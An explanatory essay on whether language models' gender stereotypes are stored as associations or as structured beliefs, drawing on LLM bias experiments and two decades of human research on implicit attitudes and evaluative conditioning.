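# Are the biases of language models associations or structured beliefs?

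## What it means for a bias to be an association or a belief

Language models learn from human writing and acquire many of the social stereotypes in it, for instance that nurses are women, or that men have careers while women have families. Psychologists and philosophers have long disputed what a stereotype is in a human mind. The more common view is that it is an association between two ideas, so that thinking of one tends to bring up the other. The rival view is that it is a belief, which represents the world as being a certain way and from which a person can draw conclusions. The same question now arises for language models, and the answer affects how to remove a bias from a model.

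OpenAI's GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagrees with the statement that women are bad at managing people. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two names, Julia and Ben, with a shuffled list of words such as "wedding" and "office", and told them to write one of the names after each word. The models tended to write Ben after career words and Julia after family words. The researchers also had GPT-4 describe Julia and Ben as a married couple running two workshops, one on weddings and one on management, and then recommend who should lead which. GPT-4 was more likely to give Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management one.

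*Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how often models agree with the stereotype linking men to careers and women to family with how often they reproduce it. GPT-4-Turbo agreed with sentences expressing the stereotype in 4% of trials, but produced the same pairing in 74% of trials when it had to fill in the names itself. For Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash, the figures were 12% and 94%. Some of the difference comes from the format, since a model can answer "neutral" on an agreement scale but not when it must pick a name. Still, random picking would produce the stereotyped pairing well under 94% of the time.

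Newer models still show the pattern. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten recent models to imagine who might have written a childish sentence, such as one about a favourite doll or a Superman figure. On their scale, 0 means the answer always matched the stereotype and 1 means it always went against it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both scored close to 0.1. Some other models went against the stereotype more often, though several did so for only one gender.

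### How a language model acquires a bias

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model predicts each next word in a vast body of text from the words before it. After each prediction, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, to make the word that actually came next more probable. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that predicting the next word is the only objective at this stage. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" more often than "he" does, weights that favour "she" predict better, and training moves the model towards them even if no developer intends it.

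A pretrained model only continues text, so developers train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. All training after the model has learned to predict text is called post-training. Heintz (2026) gives a typical order in *Fine-tuning and Alignment*, a university lecture. The model first learns from examples of instructions with good responses. Preference training then pushes it towards the kinds of answer that people rate as better or safer. The model is then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with a clear measure of success, such as writing working code. Developers do much of their work against offensive output during preference training, and this training probably explains much of GPT-4's firm answer about women managers.

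*What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (Jessica, 2024), a post on a statistics blog, offers an explanation for why that work would not change the model's response to the list of words with Ben and Julia. Fine-tuning, which further trains a finished model's weights, is like adding a small amount of very potent extra data. It changes how the model responds to the kinds of prompt those data cover. The model can still respond to the many other prompts using what it absorbed in pretraining.

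The usual definition of "bias" prejudges the question. Bai and colleagues follow social psychology and use the word for stereotypical associations. A more neutral definition is a systematic tendency in a model's output to treat social groups differently along the lines of a stereotype, whatever internal state produces it. The tendency need not rest on a falsehood. In Jessica's example, more women than men probably practise yoga, at least in Western countries, and a model that had lost all trace of this fact would contain less information about the world. Bai and colleagues add that a model with no information about stereotypes could not detect them in other people's writing.

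### "Nurse" and "woman", or "nurses are women"

An association is a link by which activating one representation tends to activate another. If a model associates *nurse* with *woman*, text about nurses makes words about women more likely, and the link can vary only in strength. A structured belief is a stored state with the form of a proposition, such as "nurses are women". *Attitude, Inference, Association*, by the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2014), uses experiments on people to argue that beliefs rather than associations underlie human bias. "Belief" here does not imply consciousness, and Mandelbaum proposes that the beliefs behind human bias are unconscious.

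Unlike an association, a belief can be true or false. The belief that all nurses are women, for example, is false because some nurses are men. A link between *nurse* and *woman* can be strong or weak, or a nuisance, but no fact about nurses could make it false, because it isn't a claim.

Beliefs also differ from associations in that they can be negated. A person or a program could hold the belief "nurses are not women" in place of "nurses are women". Weakening the link between the two concepts all the way only removes it, which doesn't amount to a denial. Mandelbaum makes a related point about inhibition, the suppression of one idea by another: it can keep a concept from becoming active, but it can't express "not". The sentence "nurses are not all women" contains both words, so in a system that stored only links, reading it would if anything strengthen the link it was meant to correct.

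For testing, the most important property of a belief is that it can serve as a premise. From "nurses are women" and "Robin is a nurse", it follows that Robin is a woman. An association gives much the same result because the word "nurse" brings up *woman*. But given "Robin is not a woman", only the belief leads to the conclusion that Robin is not a nurse. If the association runs in both directions, the mention of "woman" makes *nurse* more active, which is the opposite of what the inference requires.

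A proposition specifies how its parts are related. *What do implicit measures measure?* (Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski, 2019), a review of the human research, illustrates this with the contrast between "A causes B" and "A prevents B". The association between A and B is the same in both cases. Likewise, "nurses are women" and "nurses look after women" join the same two ideas, and only something with propositional structure can distinguish them.

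A belief can be unreasonable, as when people still think that nurses are women after meeting male nurses. Mandelbaum's test for whether a mental state is a belief is whether reasoning can change it at all. He considers a belief irrational if someone updates it badly, but he thinks an association can't be rational or irrational.

A recent experiment gives an idea of what bare association looks like in a model's output. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, gave nine models (eight small open ones and Gemini 2.5 Flash) sentences such as "Someone walked past a flower shop" and asked for the person's likely gender. The answers were female 14.2% of the time after a neutral sentence about someone walking down the street, and 34.8% of the time after a sentence that merely placed something stereotypically feminine in the scene. This shift is hard to explain as a sensible inference,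 even if women may be slightly more likely to walk past flower shops. Such an inference should be much weaker for walking past a place than for shopping there, but across all the concepts tested, the passer-by version kept 73% of the shift. Inference is even harder to defend as an explanation for a companion test, in which the prompt mentioned that Henry likes koalas and then asked for Michael's favourite food, and the answers still drifted towards koalas.

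### Three meanings of "association"

Chen and colleagues have good evidence that the models in their experiment make associative transitions, but this doesn't establish that the models store gender stereotypes as associations. Mandelbaum's paper explains why by separating three things that psychologists call association. Associative learning is acquiring something from which things occur together. An associative structure is a stored link of the kind described above. An associative transition is a move from one thought to another that happens because the second has usually followed the first, not because the first gives any reason for it.

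Mandelbaum holds that none of the three can be validly inferred from another without extra evidence. If a man has usually gone to the pub at ten, the thought "it is 10pm" may lead straight to "I should go to the pub". The transition is associative, but both thoughts are complete propositions. One bout of sickness after a meal can create a lasting link between a food and disgust, without the repeated pairing that people expect of conditioning. Repeated pairing can also produce propositions. Mandelbaum retells a story, probably invented, about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students agreed to shuffle their papers whenever he wrote on the right side of the board. Skinner could well have come to link the thought that he was writing on that side with the thought that his class was growing restless. He would have learned both thoughts by association, but each could be true or false.

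Researchers often move without comment from how a language model learns a bias to how that bias is structured. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), for example, goes directly from the fact that models train on large bodies of text to the statement that associations between words are embedded in them. Pretraining does look like associative learning on a very large scale, since the model learns from which words occur together. A link between *nurse* and female words would help a model predict "her" in "the nurse picked up her bag". But so would a stored proposition that nurses are women, together with some means of applying it to the nurse in the sentence. Training rewards the correct prediction, so on this sentence it rewards both equally. Word statistics can therefore explain why a model has a bias about nurses without showing which of the two it has learned.

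Language models are neural networks, in which weights set how strongly one unit drives another, but this doesn't mean they can contain only associations. Mandelbaum points out in a note that a network of associative connections could in principle house propositional structures, much as a brain might. Fluent output doesn't establish that a model has beliefs, either. A model may print the sentence "nurses are women" because those words often come in that order, without having stored the proposition.

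### When "belief" seems too strong a word

Many philosophers think a belief needs more than propositional form. Some hold that it must aim at the truth, others that it must cohere with a person's other beliefs. Neil Levy, to whom Mandelbaum replies at some length, thinks that beliefs should control what a person asserts. By that standard, GPT-4 does not believe that women are worse managers, because it rejects the statement when asked. Something other than that belief must lead it to assign the management workshop to Ben.

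Mandelbaum disagrees with Levy about people, but he offers a weaker term, "structured thought", to readers who hesitate to call biases beliefs. A structured thought only needs to have the form of a proposition and be able to enter into reasoning. This term is often easier to accept for language models, and choosing it over "belief" makes little difference here because both contrast with association. Mandelbaum allows that someone can reject association without accepting belief. He also expects minds to contain free-standing associations alongside their beliefs. A model could easily be mixed in the same way, with one stereotype stored as a link and another as a proposition.

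### What "implicit" can mean

Much of the literature on Ben and Julia refers to "implicit bias", and "implicit" is as ambiguous as "bias". *Implicit?* (Corneille and Hütter, 2020) reviewed two decades of research on attitudes and found three main uses of the word. Some researchers call a bias implicit when they measure it indirectly, inferring the attitude from performance on some other task, such as sorting words, rather than asking for it, as a questionnaire does. Others mean that the response is automatic, arising without intention or control. A third group means that the bias consists of associations.

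Calling a bias "implicit" can mean that it is measured indirectly, that it operates automatically, or that it is an association. These are separate claims, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. A word-sorting task measures bias indirectly, for example, but that alone doesn't reveal the structure of whatever drives the sorting. The three meanings are easy to confuse. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) combines them, defining implicit bias as automatic mental associations that researchers typically measure through indirect tasks. Bai and colleagues more carefully use "implicit" to describe the method of measurement, and they warn that it doesn't settle whether a state is conscious, in people or in models. Corneille and Hütter recommend dropping the word from attitude research altogether. That seems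 right for language models as well, since experiments on them nearly always establish only that a bias was measured indirectly.

### Why it matters to someone removing a bias

Suppose a company wants to stop its model from recommending women for nursing posts and men for management. If the cause is an association, the company needs to change the pairing, for instance by training the model on many sentences about male nurses, and arguments will do nothing. If the cause is a structured belief, evidence and argument might change it, and retraining the word pairings may miss the cause. The company should worry more if both are present. According to Mandelbaum, a belief that is often active creates an association between its parts, and if someone removes only the association, the belief restores it the next time it is active. The company could then find no bias on its word-pairing test and still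 have a model that reasons from "nurses are women" when it ranks applicants. This is masking, in which a bias disappears from the outputs that people test while the state behind it remains. Masking is worth taking seriously because when Zhao and colleagues gave two small Llama models extra preference training on harmlessness, the models' agreement with stereotyped statements fell towards zero but their stereotyped pairings hardly changed.

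## What experiments on people have shown

Psychologists have spent about two decades testing whether human biases are associations or beliefs, and researchers on language models have borrowed their methods and arguments. In most of the experiments, participants receive information about a person, a group or a product, either as repeated pairings or as a statement or argument. The experimenters then ask for an opinion directly and also infer one from an indirect test. If only pairings change the result of the indirect test, the attitude looks like an association. If arguments change it too, the attitude looks more like a belief, though that conclusion is harder to justify than it seems.

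### The Implicit Association Test

The best-known indirect test is the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. Participants use two keys to sort words and pictures into categories as fast as they can. In a test of racial attitudes, white faces might at first share a key with pleasant words, and Black faces with unpleasant words. Later the pairings switch, so that Black faces share a key with pleasant words. Many people become slower after the switch. A participant's score is the difference between their average response times under the two pairings, divided by the spread of their response times. Half of the participants usually get the pairings in the opposite order, because practice with one makes the other harder.

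The test measures only how much easier one arrangement is than the other, although its name suggests that it detects associations, and Mandelbaum quotes several psychologists who describe it that way. Someone with a strong link between *Black* and *unpleasant* would find the first arrangement easier, but so would someone who believed that Black people are dangerous.

Two other indirect tests come up often. In evaluative priming, participants briefly see a picture and then judge whether a word is good or bad. They respond faster when they regard the picture and the word as both good or both bad. In the Affect Misattribution Procedure, participants see a picture and then say how pleasant they find an unfamiliar symbol. Their feeling about the picture tends to influence their answer. Scores on the various tests correlate only weakly with one another. Mandelbaum admits this, and also that ignoring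 the differences between the tests can cause problems, but he still treats them as interchangeable.

*Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) combined 217 research reports covering 36,071 people. It found significant correlations between IAT scores and behaviour towards other groups, though they varied widely between studies. Even a strong correlation would show only that the test picks up something that affects behaviour, which could be either an association or a belief.

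### Evaluative conditioning

Creating an attitude in the laboratory helps psychologists find out what kind of state it is, because they can control what goes into it. They usually show participants something neutral, such as a stranger's face, together with something the participants already like or dislike. After enough pairings, people tend to like the face more if it came with pleasant pictures and less if it came with unpleasant ones. Psychologists call this change evaluative conditioning. Advertisers rely on it when they play appealing music over pictures of a product.

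Psychologists long assumed that evaluative conditioning was the formation of an association. Since 2007 most have accepted a definition by the Belgian psychologist Jan De Houwer that refers only to the effect, a change in how much people like something because it was paired with something good or bad. This definition leaves open what mental process produces the change, whereas the older one ruled out that question by defining every conditioned attitude as an association.

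In *Co-Occurrence and Relational Information in Evaluative Learning*, Heycke and Gawronski list several findings that are hard to explain if links simply form whenever two things appear together. The effect of the pairings depends on whether people have mental resources to spare during them, what they are trying to do at the time, and whether they can later remember which things went together. But Heycke and Gawronski also cite experiments that are hard to explain by reasoning alone, and they describe the evidence as mixed.

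### Two models of what happens between pairing and liking

The most developed theory that still includes associations is the associative-propositional evaluation model. *Evaluative Conditioning From the Perspective of the Associative-Propositional Evaluation Model* (Gawronski and Bodenhausen, 2018) describes two ways of learning that can happen at the same time. In associative learning, two concepts that are repeatedly active together become linked, regardless of how they are related or whether the person accepts what the pairing suggests. A person who keeps reading that aspirin relieves headaches would link *aspirin* with *headache*, and smokers who deny that smoking causes cancer would still link *smoking* with *cancer*. In propositional learning, the person takes in how the things are related and judges whether the information is true.

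The results of both kinds of learning go into one network. Gawronski and Bodenhausen suppose that this network has layers, with *aspirin* and *headache* at a lower level and a concept such as *relieves* at a higher level, specifying how the two are related. *Aspirin* and *headache* can also be linked directly at the lower level.

When the person next sees aspirin, the concept becomes active and activation spreads to the concepts linked to it. If it reaches something unpleasant, the immediate reaction is negative, and an indirect test is supposed to measure this reaction. When asked for an opinion, the person has time to work out what "aspirin relieves headaches" implies, and gives a favourable answer. The model therefore predicts that direct and indirect measures will diverge whenever a pairing leads to one evaluation and the relation implies the opposite.

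De Houwer's rival account has no separate associative learning. De Houwer (2018), in *Propositional Models of Evaluative Conditioning*, holds that a pairing can change liking only after the person has formed a proposition about how the two things are related. It may be a very thin proposition, such as "A occurs together with B". He works through the example of a stranger's photograph that repeatedly appears with a beautiful landscape:

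1. The participant notices the pattern and forms the proposition that the stranger and the landscape occur together. This happens in working memory, the small store of information that a person is using at the moment.
2. The participant already holds a more general proposition, that things which occur together tend to have other features in common, including whether they are good or bad.
3. From these two premises the participant infers that the stranger is good. The inference can be careful, or it can be quick and nearly effortless.
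4. The conclusion goes into long-term memory. The next time the photograph appears, its similarity to what is stored brings back "this person is good", with no need to repeat the inference.

How much a participant likes something reflects the evaluative propositions in working memory at that moment. Pairings matter only as a source of information, so other sources should also change liking. De Houwer reports that just telling people that one thing will be paired with another changes how much they like the first, on both direct and indirect measures.

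Both models allow for quick reactions, unreasonable attitudes and knowledge of relations, so they are harder to tell apart than their names suggest. Gawronski and Bodenhausen reject the idea that associations and propositions are two forms of storage. They regard what to call a network that encodes "aspirin relieves headaches" as a matter of semantics. De Houwer replies that if such a network encodes a claim that can be true or false, it is a propositional model. By the definitions used so far, he is right, and the state would count as a structured belief whatever it is made of. The remaining disagreement is about whether people also have a bare link between *aspirin* and *headache*, in addition to what they know about the relation.

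### Mandelbaum's argument

Mandelbaum approaches the question by asking how attitudes change. On his account, an association can change in two ways. In extinction, one of the linked things keeps appearing without the other until the link weakens. To break the link between salt and pepper, someone would have to keep meeting each without the other. In counterconditioning, the thing appears with something of the opposite value. Argument doesn't change an association. If a man thinks of beer whenever it is 10pm, good advice against thinking of beer may make him feel bad about doing so, but it won't change the link.

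His argument has two premises:

1. If an implicit bias is an association, then only extinction or counterconditioning can change it.
2. Arguments and evidence do change implicit biases, in ways that amount to neither extinction nor counterconditioning.

It follows that those biases are not associations. Mandelbaum proposes that they are unconscious beliefs, although he says that showing the associative view to be false is enough for one paper.

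The argument is valid, so its conclusion depends on whether the premises are true. It also works in only one direction, because a bias that resists argument could equally be an association or a stubbornly held belief. Changing a bias through pairings doesn't count against its being a belief either. *(When) Do Counterattitudinal Exemplars Shift Implicit Racial Evaluations?* (Kurdi, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) revisits a well-known 2001 finding that seeing admired Black people such as Colin Powell and hated white people such as the murderer Jeffrey Dahmer can reduce anti-Black bias on an IAT. That could be counterconditioning, but examples are also evidence, and someone who believed something bad about Black people in general might revise the belief on seeing them.

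### Enemies, arguments and peers

For his second premise, Mandelbaum relies on experiments in which association and reasoning would produce different results. The clearest case, a 2005 study by Gawronski, Walther and Blank, concerns the enemy of an enemy. Participants saw a photograph of a stranger along with statements about that person that were either all favourable or all unfavourable. They were then told whether this stranger liked or disliked a second one. Each participant saw several such pairs, and the researchers measured their reactions with an evaluative priming task.

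If a participant has learned to dislike Adam, and Adam dislikes Ben, then Ben is paired with two negative things, a disliked man and an act of dislike. An associative account that adds up values therefore predicts a bad reaction to Ben, but participants reacted favourably to people in Ben's position. When someone they disliked liked the second stranger, they reacted negatively to that stranger, although adding a negative and a positive value predicts a roughly neutral reaction. Mandelbaum notes that inhibition can't explain the favourable reaction to Ben either, since suppressing a bad reaction would leave no reaction rather than a good one.

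This result is less secure than Mandelbaum's account suggests. Heycke and Gawronski report that the reversal appeared in the first experiment of the 2005 paper but not in the second, where reactions on the indirect measure followed the pairing regardless of who liked whom.

In 2009, Briñol and colleagues tested whether the strength of an argument affects IAT scores. Two groups read messages in favour of hiring more African American professors at their university. One group read strong arguments, that this would improve teaching and reduce class sizes by a quarter without raising fees. The other read weak arguments, including that the university would look trendy and its current professors would have more time for themselves. Both messages mentioned African American professors equally often, but the group that read the strong arguments afterwards showed less anti-Black bias on an IAT. In a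 second experiment, scores on a vegetable IAT improved when people learned that vegetables contain more vitamins than most supplements, but not when they learned that vegetables are popular at weddings because they look beautiful on the plate.

Both messages should have changed an association, since both paired the topic with pleasant things. Mandelbaum argues that the difference in their effects shows that the quality of the reasons caused the change.

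Sechrist and Stangor (2001) studied another kind of evidence, the opinions of one's peers. They used a questionnaire on racial attitudes to divide white students into a more prejudiced and a less prejudiced group. They then told half of each group that 81% of students at their college agreed with them, and told the other half that most disagreed. Each student next entered a waiting room where a Black person working with the experimenters was sitting. The more prejudiced students sat farther from this person if they had been told they were in the majority than if they had been told they were in the minority. Among the less prejudiced students, those told they were in the majority sat closer.

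Mandelbaum argues that associations would produce the reverse in the prejudiced students. Agreement feels good, so students who had just heard that others agreed with them should have been in a better mood and reacted more mildly to the person in the waiting room. The weakest part of his case is that it treats seating distance as an indirect measure. People can choose deliberately where to sit, and a prejudiced student who has just learned that others disapprove may sit closer to avoid looking bad. A follow-up using reaction times is harder to explain this way. After a reference to African Americans, prejudiced students recognised stereotypical words faster if they had heard that their peers agreed with them than if they had heard that their peers disagreed.

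### 240 pairings against one sentence

Another experiment described in Mandelbaum's paper directly compares the effects of repeated word pairings and a simple statement. In 2006, Gregg and colleagues invented two tribes, the Niffites and the Luupites. One group of participants went through 240 rounds of conditioning, in which one tribe appeared with words such as "barbaric" and the other with words such as "benevolent". A second group was only told to suppose that one tribe was peaceful and civilised and the other savage. On an IAT, the two groups showed equally strong preferences.

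A further experiment added two more tribes. After the first stage, the participants who had only supposed something about the original tribes learned that the Jebbians were equivalent to the Niffites and the Haasians to the Luupites. Their preferences between the new tribes were as strong as those that conditioning had produced for the original ones, although the Jebbians had never been paired with anything barbaric. The participants had to combine their supposition with what they had learned about the new tribes. Using information as a premise in this way distinguishes a belief from an association.

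Gregg and colleagues then tried to undo the preferences. Reversing the pairings (counterconditioning) had no effect. Telling people to suppose that the good tribe was now bad and the bad one good made the preferences less extreme but did not reverse them. Mandelbaum emphasises that one sentence did more than many pairings. Mann, Kurdi and Banaji (2019), in *How effectively can implicit evaluations be updated?*, emphasise instead that a first impression can linger on indirect measures after people have given it up when asked. Both readings fit the data. A belief need not yield completely to new information, as Mandelbaum says, but a person who simply believed the second instruction should have ended up preferring the other tribe.

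The failure of counterconditioning is also weak evidence about whether an attitude is an association or a structured belief, because De Houwer notes that conditioned likes and dislikes are relatively insensitive to extinction in general. It does count against the view that pairings readily reverse an association.

### Reasoning that leaves an association behind

People who think biases are associations can accept nearly all of these results and still reject Mandelbaum's conclusion if they hold a dual-process theory, on which both associative and propositional processes shape attitudes. In Gawronski and Bodenhausen's dual-process model, every proposition a person considers is itself a pattern of activated associations, so reasoning can change which associations are active and may form new ones.

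A participant who learns that the disliked Adam dislikes Ben may think, "I'd probably get on with Ben." That thought pairs Ben with something pleasant, which could form a positive link. The link would then produce a favourable reaction on the priming task, even though the participant's reasoning about Ben may be over by the time the task begins. Similarly, readers of a strong argument probably have more favourable thoughts about Black professors than readers of a weak one. Briñol and colleagues couldn't control for the pairings in those thoughts, although they equalised the pairings in the text.

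Mandelbaum's own distinctions support this defence. If the way a person acquires an attitude doesn't determine its structure, they could acquire an association through inference. Mandelbaum's example of food aversion also shows that a strong association can form without many repetitions, which makes it less surprising that a single supposition about the Niffites had as much effect as 240 pairings.

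Mandelbaum's first premise was plausible because associations seemed not to respond to reasons. If this defence is right and reasoning can freely create, strengthen and counteract associations, then an associative theory no longer predicts that arguments will fail to change implicit attitudes, and it is hard to say what result would count against it. The experiments do rule out the stricter view, held by some psychologists in 2006, that implicit attitudes respond only to pairings. They show that people form some implicit attitudes by reasoning, but they don't establish that people then store a proposition.

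### Sunscreen and skin cancer

In a better test, the pairing of two things and the relation between them should have opposite effects on people's opinions. Graphic images on cigarette packets are supposed to make cigarettes unappealing. Heycke and Gawronski imagine a health campaign that promotes sunscreen by printing pictures of skin cancer on the bottle. People would understand that sunscreen prevents cancer, but if pairings create links regardless of meaning, the pictures could still make sunscreen less appealing.

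In 2017, Hu, Gawronski and Balas tested this with invented medicines. Participants saw each medicine with a picture of a health condition and learned whether it caused or prevented the condition. In the first two experiments, people said they liked medicines that prevented something bad but reacted negatively to them on indirect measures, as the associative-propositional model predicts. In the third experiment, their reactions to these medicines were positive on the indirect measure too. Other researchers found that the relation between the paired items weakened the effect of the pairing on the indirect measure but did not reverse it.

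Even a consistent split between direct and indirect tests would have been ambiguous, because only the indirect tests demand fast answers. Under time pressure, someone who has stored "this medicine prevents headaches" may retrieve only that it has something to do with headaches. They would then react negatively to the medicine even though they had learned only a proposition. The structure of the tests also matters. Mandelbaum cites work by Payne and colleagues in which direct and indirect attitudes became more similar as the two tests became more alike in structure.

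Heycke and Gawronski therefore measured the influence of pairing and relation in a single task. Participants learned about medicines as before, then said whether they would choose each one. The researchers assumed that every answer has one of three sources. The relation determines the answer with probability R. If it doesn't, the pairing alone determines the answer with probability C. If neither does, the participant answers "yes" with probability B, which reflects a general tendency towards or away from "yes".

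| What the participant learned | Answer if the relation decides | Answer if the pairing decides | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes something good | yes | yes | R + (1 − R)C + (1 − R)(1 − C)B |
| Prevents something good | no | yes | (1 − R)C + (1 − R)(1 − C)B |
| Causes something bad | no | no | (1 − R)(1 − C)B |
| Prevents something bad | yes | no | R + (1 − R)(1 − C)B |

The bottom two rows differ by R, which is how often the relation decides. The middle two rows differ by (1 − R)C, so dividing that difference by 1 − R gives C. As an invented example, suppose that people choose a medicine that prevents something bad 76% of the time, one that causes something bad 16% of the time, and one that prevents something good 24% of the time. Then R is 0.76 − 0.16 = 0.60. The middle rows differ by 0.08, and dividing that by 0.40 gives a C of 0.20. The relation therefore decides 60%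 of the answers, and the pairing decides a fifth of the rest.

Studies using this method have generally found that both the pairing and the relation affect liking. An effect of pairing does not by itself prove that people have associations. De Houwer points out that someone can hold two propositions at once, "this prevents headaches" and "this goes together with headaches", and that the second may affect liking in addition to the first. Heycke and Gawronski object that if theorists can always appeal to a second proposition like this, no experiment could separate the two theories. De Houwer answers that his model still makes its own predictions. For example, the effect of pairings should shrink if experimenters undermine people's assumption that things which occur together are alike. In Heycke and Gawronski's data, the effects of relations matched the predictions of both theories, but the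 effects of pairings did not fit either theory well.

In *Is Less of an Unhealthy Ingredient Healthy or Unhealthy?*, Gawronski, Luke and Ng extended the method to claims about quantity. Participants read that invented food brands contained more or less of something healthy, such as calcium, or unhealthy, such as sodium. They then had one second to judge whether each brand was healthy. A brand with less sodium is presumably healthier, but if mere pairing had an effect, appearing together with sodium would make the brand seem less healthy. Over seven experiments, the effect of quantity was strong, and the evidence for an effect of mere pairing was rather weak.

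To test the competing theories, the researchers varied how long participants had to study the information, how often it appeared, how quickly they had to answer and how much time passed before the test. If pairings create links automatically, the effect of pairing should depend mainly on how often people see the pair. If the effect of pairing comes from incomplete retrieval, then whatever helps people remember "less sodium", rather than just "sodium", should weaken it and strengthen the effect of quantity. Across several experiments, the effect of quantity changed much as expected, while the results for pairing were mixed. Gawronski and colleagues explain their findings by propositional inference during learning and selective retrieval afterwards, even though Gawronski is one of the two psychologists behind the leading theory of associative attitude learning.

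### The wider record

Individual experiments have given conflicting results, so the pooled evidence matters more. *How Do Explicit and Implicit Evaluations Shift?* (Kurdi, Morehouse and Dunham, 2023) combined 660 effect sizes from 23,255 participants. When the relation and the pairing pointed in opposite directions, the relation had more influence on average, on both direct and indirect measures. Its advantage was much smaller on indirect measures and varied greatly between studies. Relations had more influence when people were learning about something new than when they already knew it, when the information about the relation came close in time to the pairings, and when researchers used the Affect Misattribution Procedure instead of the IAT. The first of these differences limits what experiments with invented groups, such as the Niffites, can show about social bias, because people grow up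 with opinions about real groups.

In *Implicit Evaluations Reflect Causal Information*, Kurdi, Morris and Cushman (2019) had 1,082 people watch a machine. Some objects set it off, while others only appeared alongside it. Indirect measures distinguished the causes from the objects that were merely present, a difference that a bare association cannot represent.

Researchers have also looked for a boundary using a distinction from research on learning by reward. A learner can store a value for each option based on how well it has turned out in the past, or it can work out the value afresh from what it knows the option leads to. Suppose a learner knows that a red door leads to a room with a prize, then discovers, without going through the door again, that the prize has gone. Only a learner that works out the consequences will immediately think less of the door. In 2019, Kurdi, Gershman and Banaji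 found that people's stated opinions changed in this situation but their IAT scores did not, which suggested that implicit attitudes might be stored values. In 2025, Melnikoff and Kurdi reached the opposite conclusion with 2,572 participants.

Later studies have also cast doubt on a famous experiment that favoured associations. In *Of Two Minds* (2006), Rydell and colleagues told participants about a man's good behaviour while flashing negative words too briefly for them to read. Participants said that they liked the man, but their IAT scores were negative. Statements seemed to have shaped one attitude and pairings another, in the same people at the same time. Heycke and colleagues repeated the experiment twice in 2018, with plans registered in advance, and the indirect measures did not follow the flashed words in either study.

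This evidence favours propositional learning as the main source of new attitudes, including those that indirect tests detect. It gives much less support to the idea that links form automatically, regardless of meaning. Such links could still explain why relations influence indirect measures less than direct ones, but incomplete retrieval would explain this too.

### Old attitudes that return

Most of these experiments measure an attitude minutes after trying to change it. Across 492 studies with 87,418 participants, many kinds of procedure shifted scores on indirect measures, but the shifts were usually small, and few studies checked whether they lasted. Changes in the scores also did not explain changes in behaviour. A procedure can therefore change people's scores with little effect on what causes their behaviour.

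One reason may be that new learning is tied to where it took place. Gawronski and colleagues have studied this by giving people information about a man against different background colours. Participants might first read that he does good things, on a yellow screen, and then that he does bad things, on a blue one. An indirect test then measures how they react to him when the background is blue, yellow, or a colour they haven't seen before.

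The researchers suggest that people store first impressions without much regard to context. Information that contradicts an impression is surprising, so people pay attention to the circumstances and store them with the new information. If so, people's reactions should follow the new information on the blue screen and the first impression on any other screen.

In 2015, Gawronski and colleagues pooled all their studies of this effect, including unpublished ones and those that had failed to find it. The old attitude tended to return. The average effect was 0.249 standard deviations when participants went back to the original background and 0.174 when the background was new. Both effects were small but reliably above zero. The second is more troubling for anyone trying to remove a bias, because nothing about an unfamiliar background should have reminded participants of their first impression.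 An experimenter who tested participants only on the blue screen would have concluded that the first impression was gone.

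## What each account predicts for a language model

If an argument reduces a bias, the bias isn't purely associative, but associations may still help to produce it. The philosopher Nick Byrd makes this point in *What We Can (And Can't) Infer About Implicit Bias From Debiasing Experiments*. He imagines a science columnist who reads that factors other than calories affect body weight and wrongly concludes that calories don't matter. The finding shows only that weight doesn't depend on calories alone.

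Under Byrd's stricter rule, researchers can conclude that no association contributes to a bias only if they try to change the bias with both pairings and reasons, and only the reasons work. If both work, both kinds of process may contribute.

Byrd's rule blocks several inferences about language models. Suppose putting good evidence about women managers in the prompt makes a model more likely to give Julia the management workshop. The model may still have a link between *man* and *management*. If developers get the same result by training the model on sentences about women managers, the model may still have had a belief about them. If neither treatment works, both may have been too weak. The rule is easier to follow with models than with people, because an experimenter can give pairings to one copy of a model and arguments to an identical copy.

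Byrd concludes that human implicit bias is at least partly associative. He sets aside some of Mandelbaum's evidence because the report on strong and weak arguments for hiring Black professors gives no sample size, and the seating experiment divided about 50 students among four groups. He relies more on larger experiments, which mostly used counterconditioning. In one experiment with around 5,000 participants, eight of nine brief procedures immediately reduced bias on a race IAT, but none of the reductions was detectable two to four days later.

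His conclusion also depends on the assumption that any bias changed by an associative procedure is at least partly associative. Byrd grants this for the sake of argument, but the procedures were probably not purely associative, since admirable examples can also serve as evidence.

### Between association and belief

Mandelbaum treats implicit bias as one uniform phenomenon but admits that this is an idealisation and probably false. Other philosophers have proposed states that are neither bare associations nor ordinary beliefs, such as Tamar Gendler's "alief". As Spaulding explains in *Beliefs and biases* (2021), Gendler thinks that beliefs change with the evidence and aliefs with habit, so a reaction that new evidence wouldn't alter comes from an alief.

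Training on many examples is the closest thing a language model has to habit, so an alief about nurses should change with enough retraining but not with a paragraph of statistics in the prompt. A model without added memory starts each new conversation unchanged, so a bias that returns in a new conversation hasn't necessarily resisted the evidence. The experimenter has to look for the effect of the statistics in the same conversation that presents them.

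Neil Levy thinks implicit attitudes have the structure of propositions but respond to other thoughts too unevenly to be beliefs. He calls them "patchy endorsements". A model with a patchy endorsement of "nurses are women" might use it to choose a pronoun but not to guess who needs the women's changing room. This is still a structured belief by the definition used so far, even though the model uses it in only some inferences, so a single missing inference can't show that a bias lacks structure.

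Spaulding points out that defenders of the belief view can easily reply to critics like Levy that ordinary beliefs are patchy too. Parents go on believing that their children are the cleverest, and conspiracy theorists ignore most of the evidence against their theories. Spaulding would rather find out exactly what information a bias contains, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it responds properly to evidence. One male nurse refutes "all nurses are women" but hardly affects "most nurses are women", so a model that doesn't change its answers after reading about him may be ignoring the evidence or giving it the right weight.

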